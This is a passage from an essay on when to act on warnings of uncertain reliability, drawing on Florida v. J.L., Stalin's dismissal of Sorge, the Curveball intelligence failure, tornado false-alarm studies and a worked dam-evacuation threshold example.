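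In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected an exception for tips about guns. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that it would allow "any person seeking to harass another" to cause an embarrassing search with one anonymous call. She also doubted that judges could confine the exception to guns. Several appeals courts had already held that people carrying large amounts of drugs can be expected to have guns, so a tip about drugs might soon be enough too.

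But the Court didn't decide whether a report of a bomb would need as much support as a report of a gun. It also left open whether officials in places such as airports and schools could search people on weaker information.

An exception that let police search people on an anonymous report of a bomb would have the same weakness as one for guns, because a malicious caller would say "bomb" instead of "gun". The exception might still be sensible, since a missed bomb could kill so many people, but it would need severe penalties for false reports and some way of tracing callers. The department's brief mentioned about 37,000 American gun deaths in 1990, which shows how much harm guns do, but the argument also needs an estimate of how many anonymous tips about guns are false.

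The Court's worry applies less to the engineer, because Ginsburg contrasted anonymous callers with known informants, whose reputations the police can assess and whom they can hold responsible for false reports. But a needless evacuation does far more harm than a needless frisk. The judges were also protecting a constitutional right, which limits what the police may do even when a search would probably prevent more harm than it caused.

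### Sorge and Curveball

Governments have both ignored true warnings and acted on false ones. Richard Sorge was a German who spied for the Soviet Union in Tokyo, where the German ambassador confided in him. His work required him to deceive other Germans, and his Soviet superiors had to decide whether he was deceiving them too. In The Japan Times' *Stalin felt Sorge was Nazi spy in 1938* (2000), Sergei Kondrashev, a former senior KGB official, said that Stalin had thought as early as 1936 that Sorge was a double agent working for Germany. Kondrashev, who wrote the 1964 KGB report that cleared Sorge, said this was why Stalin ignored Sorge's warning of a German invasion in June 1941. The invasion began on 22 June.

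Distrust of Sorge can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin dismissed many other warnings. According to HistoryNet, Filipp Golikov, who ran Soviet military intelligence, told Stalin what he wanted to hear by treating the warnings as British or German disinformation. Some Soviet intelligence stations had sent false reports, and Germany was trying to reassure Stalin.

The Soviets could check the German preparations. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson says they knew about them and were getting ready for war themselves. They couldn't check when Hitler would attack, and the warnings disagreed about the date. According to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the warnings Stalin received gave at least 14 specific dates, nearly all of which had passed without an attack. In a message sent on 21 June, Sorge called war inevitable but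 gave no date.

The missed dates may have made the remaining warnings seem less urgent than they were. Suppose Stalin had begun the year thinking there was a 60% chance of an invasion between March and August, with each month equally likely. After three quiet months, the chance of an invasion by the end of August would have fallen to about 43%. But the chance of one in the next month would have risen from 10% to about 14%, because fewer months remained in which it could come.

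American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* explains that Germany's intelligence service controlled him and the CIA never had access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him. Because these reports all came from one man, they were no more independent of each other than the messages from Pujol's imaginary sub-agents.

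Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. According to the National Security Archive, both major American inquiries found that this claim rested mainly on Curveball. Curveball had made up the mobile biological weapons facilities, and the presidential WMD Commission reported in 2005 that investigators found none after the invasion.

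His claim was hard to check while UN inspectors were out of Iraq, from 1998 to November 2002. When they returned, about four months before the invasion, they could visit places he had described. American officials could also have tried much harder to question him and investigate his past. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on his reports without trying to validate them, and analysts discounted early signs that he was unstable.

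The 1% threshold is too low for both cases. If the warnings to Stalin were a British trick to draw him into war, as some Soviet intelligence officers thought, mobilising the army might have caused the war he wanted to avoid. In Iraq, the supposed precaution was itself a war. If acting would do half as much harm as it would prevent, the report should be at least 50% likely to be true before anyone acts on it, and a single unchecked source would seldom be enough.

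These two cases can't show whether governments more often ignore true warnings or believe false ones. They are famous because the mistakes were disastrous, and historians write much less about false warnings that governments sensibly ignored. Answering the question would require a record of every warning that reached governments over some period, including whether they believed it and whether it was true. Even that record would be misleading if precautions had prevented some of the attacks, because the warnings about those attacks would look false afterwards.

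The less common mistake may also be the one to worry about. In a million days, a minister who acted on every warning from the better engineer would order 9,990 needless evacuations and miss only 100 failures, but would still be right to act on every warning.

### Whether people stop responding

Even an honest false alarm could do lasting harm if it led people in the valley to ignore the next warning. Forecasters call this the cry-wolf effect, and American tornado warnings are useful for studying it because about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

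The evidence on the effect of false alarms is mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted whether people took shelter, but not how common they thought false alarms were. It also cites research by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter finding that high false-alarm rates raised deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%. But much of the earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

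Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate for tornadoes did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how often tornadoes strike, so it is hard to isolate the effect of false alarms with a survey.

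An experiment avoids this problem. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked 2,000 people in Britain to decide over ten rounds whether to buy protection against extreme weather. In each round, participants had 500 points and saw a forecast before deciding. For the first nine rounds, one group received fairly accurate forecasts and another received many false alarms. When a warning came in the tenth round, the first group was willing to spend an average of 330 points on protection and the second 305, about 8% less.

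That effect is surprisingly small. In the first nine rounds, warnings were designed to be right about 72% of the time for the first group and 43% for the second. Someone who paid in proportion to that risk would have paid about 40% less in the second group than in the first. The forecasts also stated a probability of extreme weather, and people responded to this much more than to their experience of false alarms. They could win or lose only a few pounds, though, whereas acting on a real warning can mean leaving home in the middle of the night.

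The minister can add the loss of trust to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose one needless evacuation makes 8% of residents ignore the next order, and there is a 10% chance that the next order will precede a real flood. The average extra loss is 10% of 8, or 0.8. The minister should then evacuate if:

100 × p > 1 + 0.8 × (1 − p)

This raises the threshold from 1% to about 1.8%. A warning that puts the chance of failure at 8.3% still justifies an evacuation, but the minister should hesitate over one that puts it only just above 1%.

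The ministry can probably limit the damage by explaining what happened. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. If the minister tells residents beforehand that the dam will probably hold, they will have less reason to feel deceived if it does. Some may also decide to stay, but nobody will have left because of an exaggeration.

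### Smaller and reversible precautions

The minister may have choices between evacuating everyone and doing nothing. The Justice Department's brief quotes an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Adams v. Williams*, which approved an "intermediate response" when police lack enough evidence for an arrest. An officer can briefly stop a suspicious person while finding out more. Similarly, the minister can move hospital patients, station buses in the valley and tell residents to pack.

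Suppose these preparations cost 0.1 and would prevent a loss of 40 if the dam failed. They are worth making if the probability of failure is above 0.25%. A full evacuation costs another 0.9 and prevents a further loss of 60, so it is better than preparation alone only if the probability is above 1.5%.

| Probability of failure | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Do nothing |
| 0.25% to 1.5% | Prepare, but don't evacuate |
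| Above 1.5% | Evacuate |

The less reliable engineer's warning, at 0.9%, now justifies preparations but not an evacuation. The minister no longer has to choose between ignoring the warning and clearing the valley.

Preparations are especially useful when more evidence is coming. If a gauge reading is due at noon, a minister who spends the morning moving patients will need less time to evacuate everyone else afterwards. Residents who have packed can unpack if the reading is normal. Some partial measures are harder to undo, since a frail patient may die on the journey.

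Stalin, too, might have found an option between mobilising and waiting. Moving aircraft back from the border, for example, would have been hard to mistake for preparations to attack Germany.

Smaller responses also make lying less rewarding. An engineer who needs a full evacuation to save their department gains little if a false warning produces only a few buses and a second inspection. But small precautions can become so frequent that nobody takes them seriously, and a liar who learns what evidence triggers the next step may try to fake that evidence.

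The representatives in Yudkowsky's story could have responded to the Keeper in stages. They could have slowed the technologies for a year, built the safeguards she needed before she could explain herself, and made the rest of her plan depend on what she then told them.
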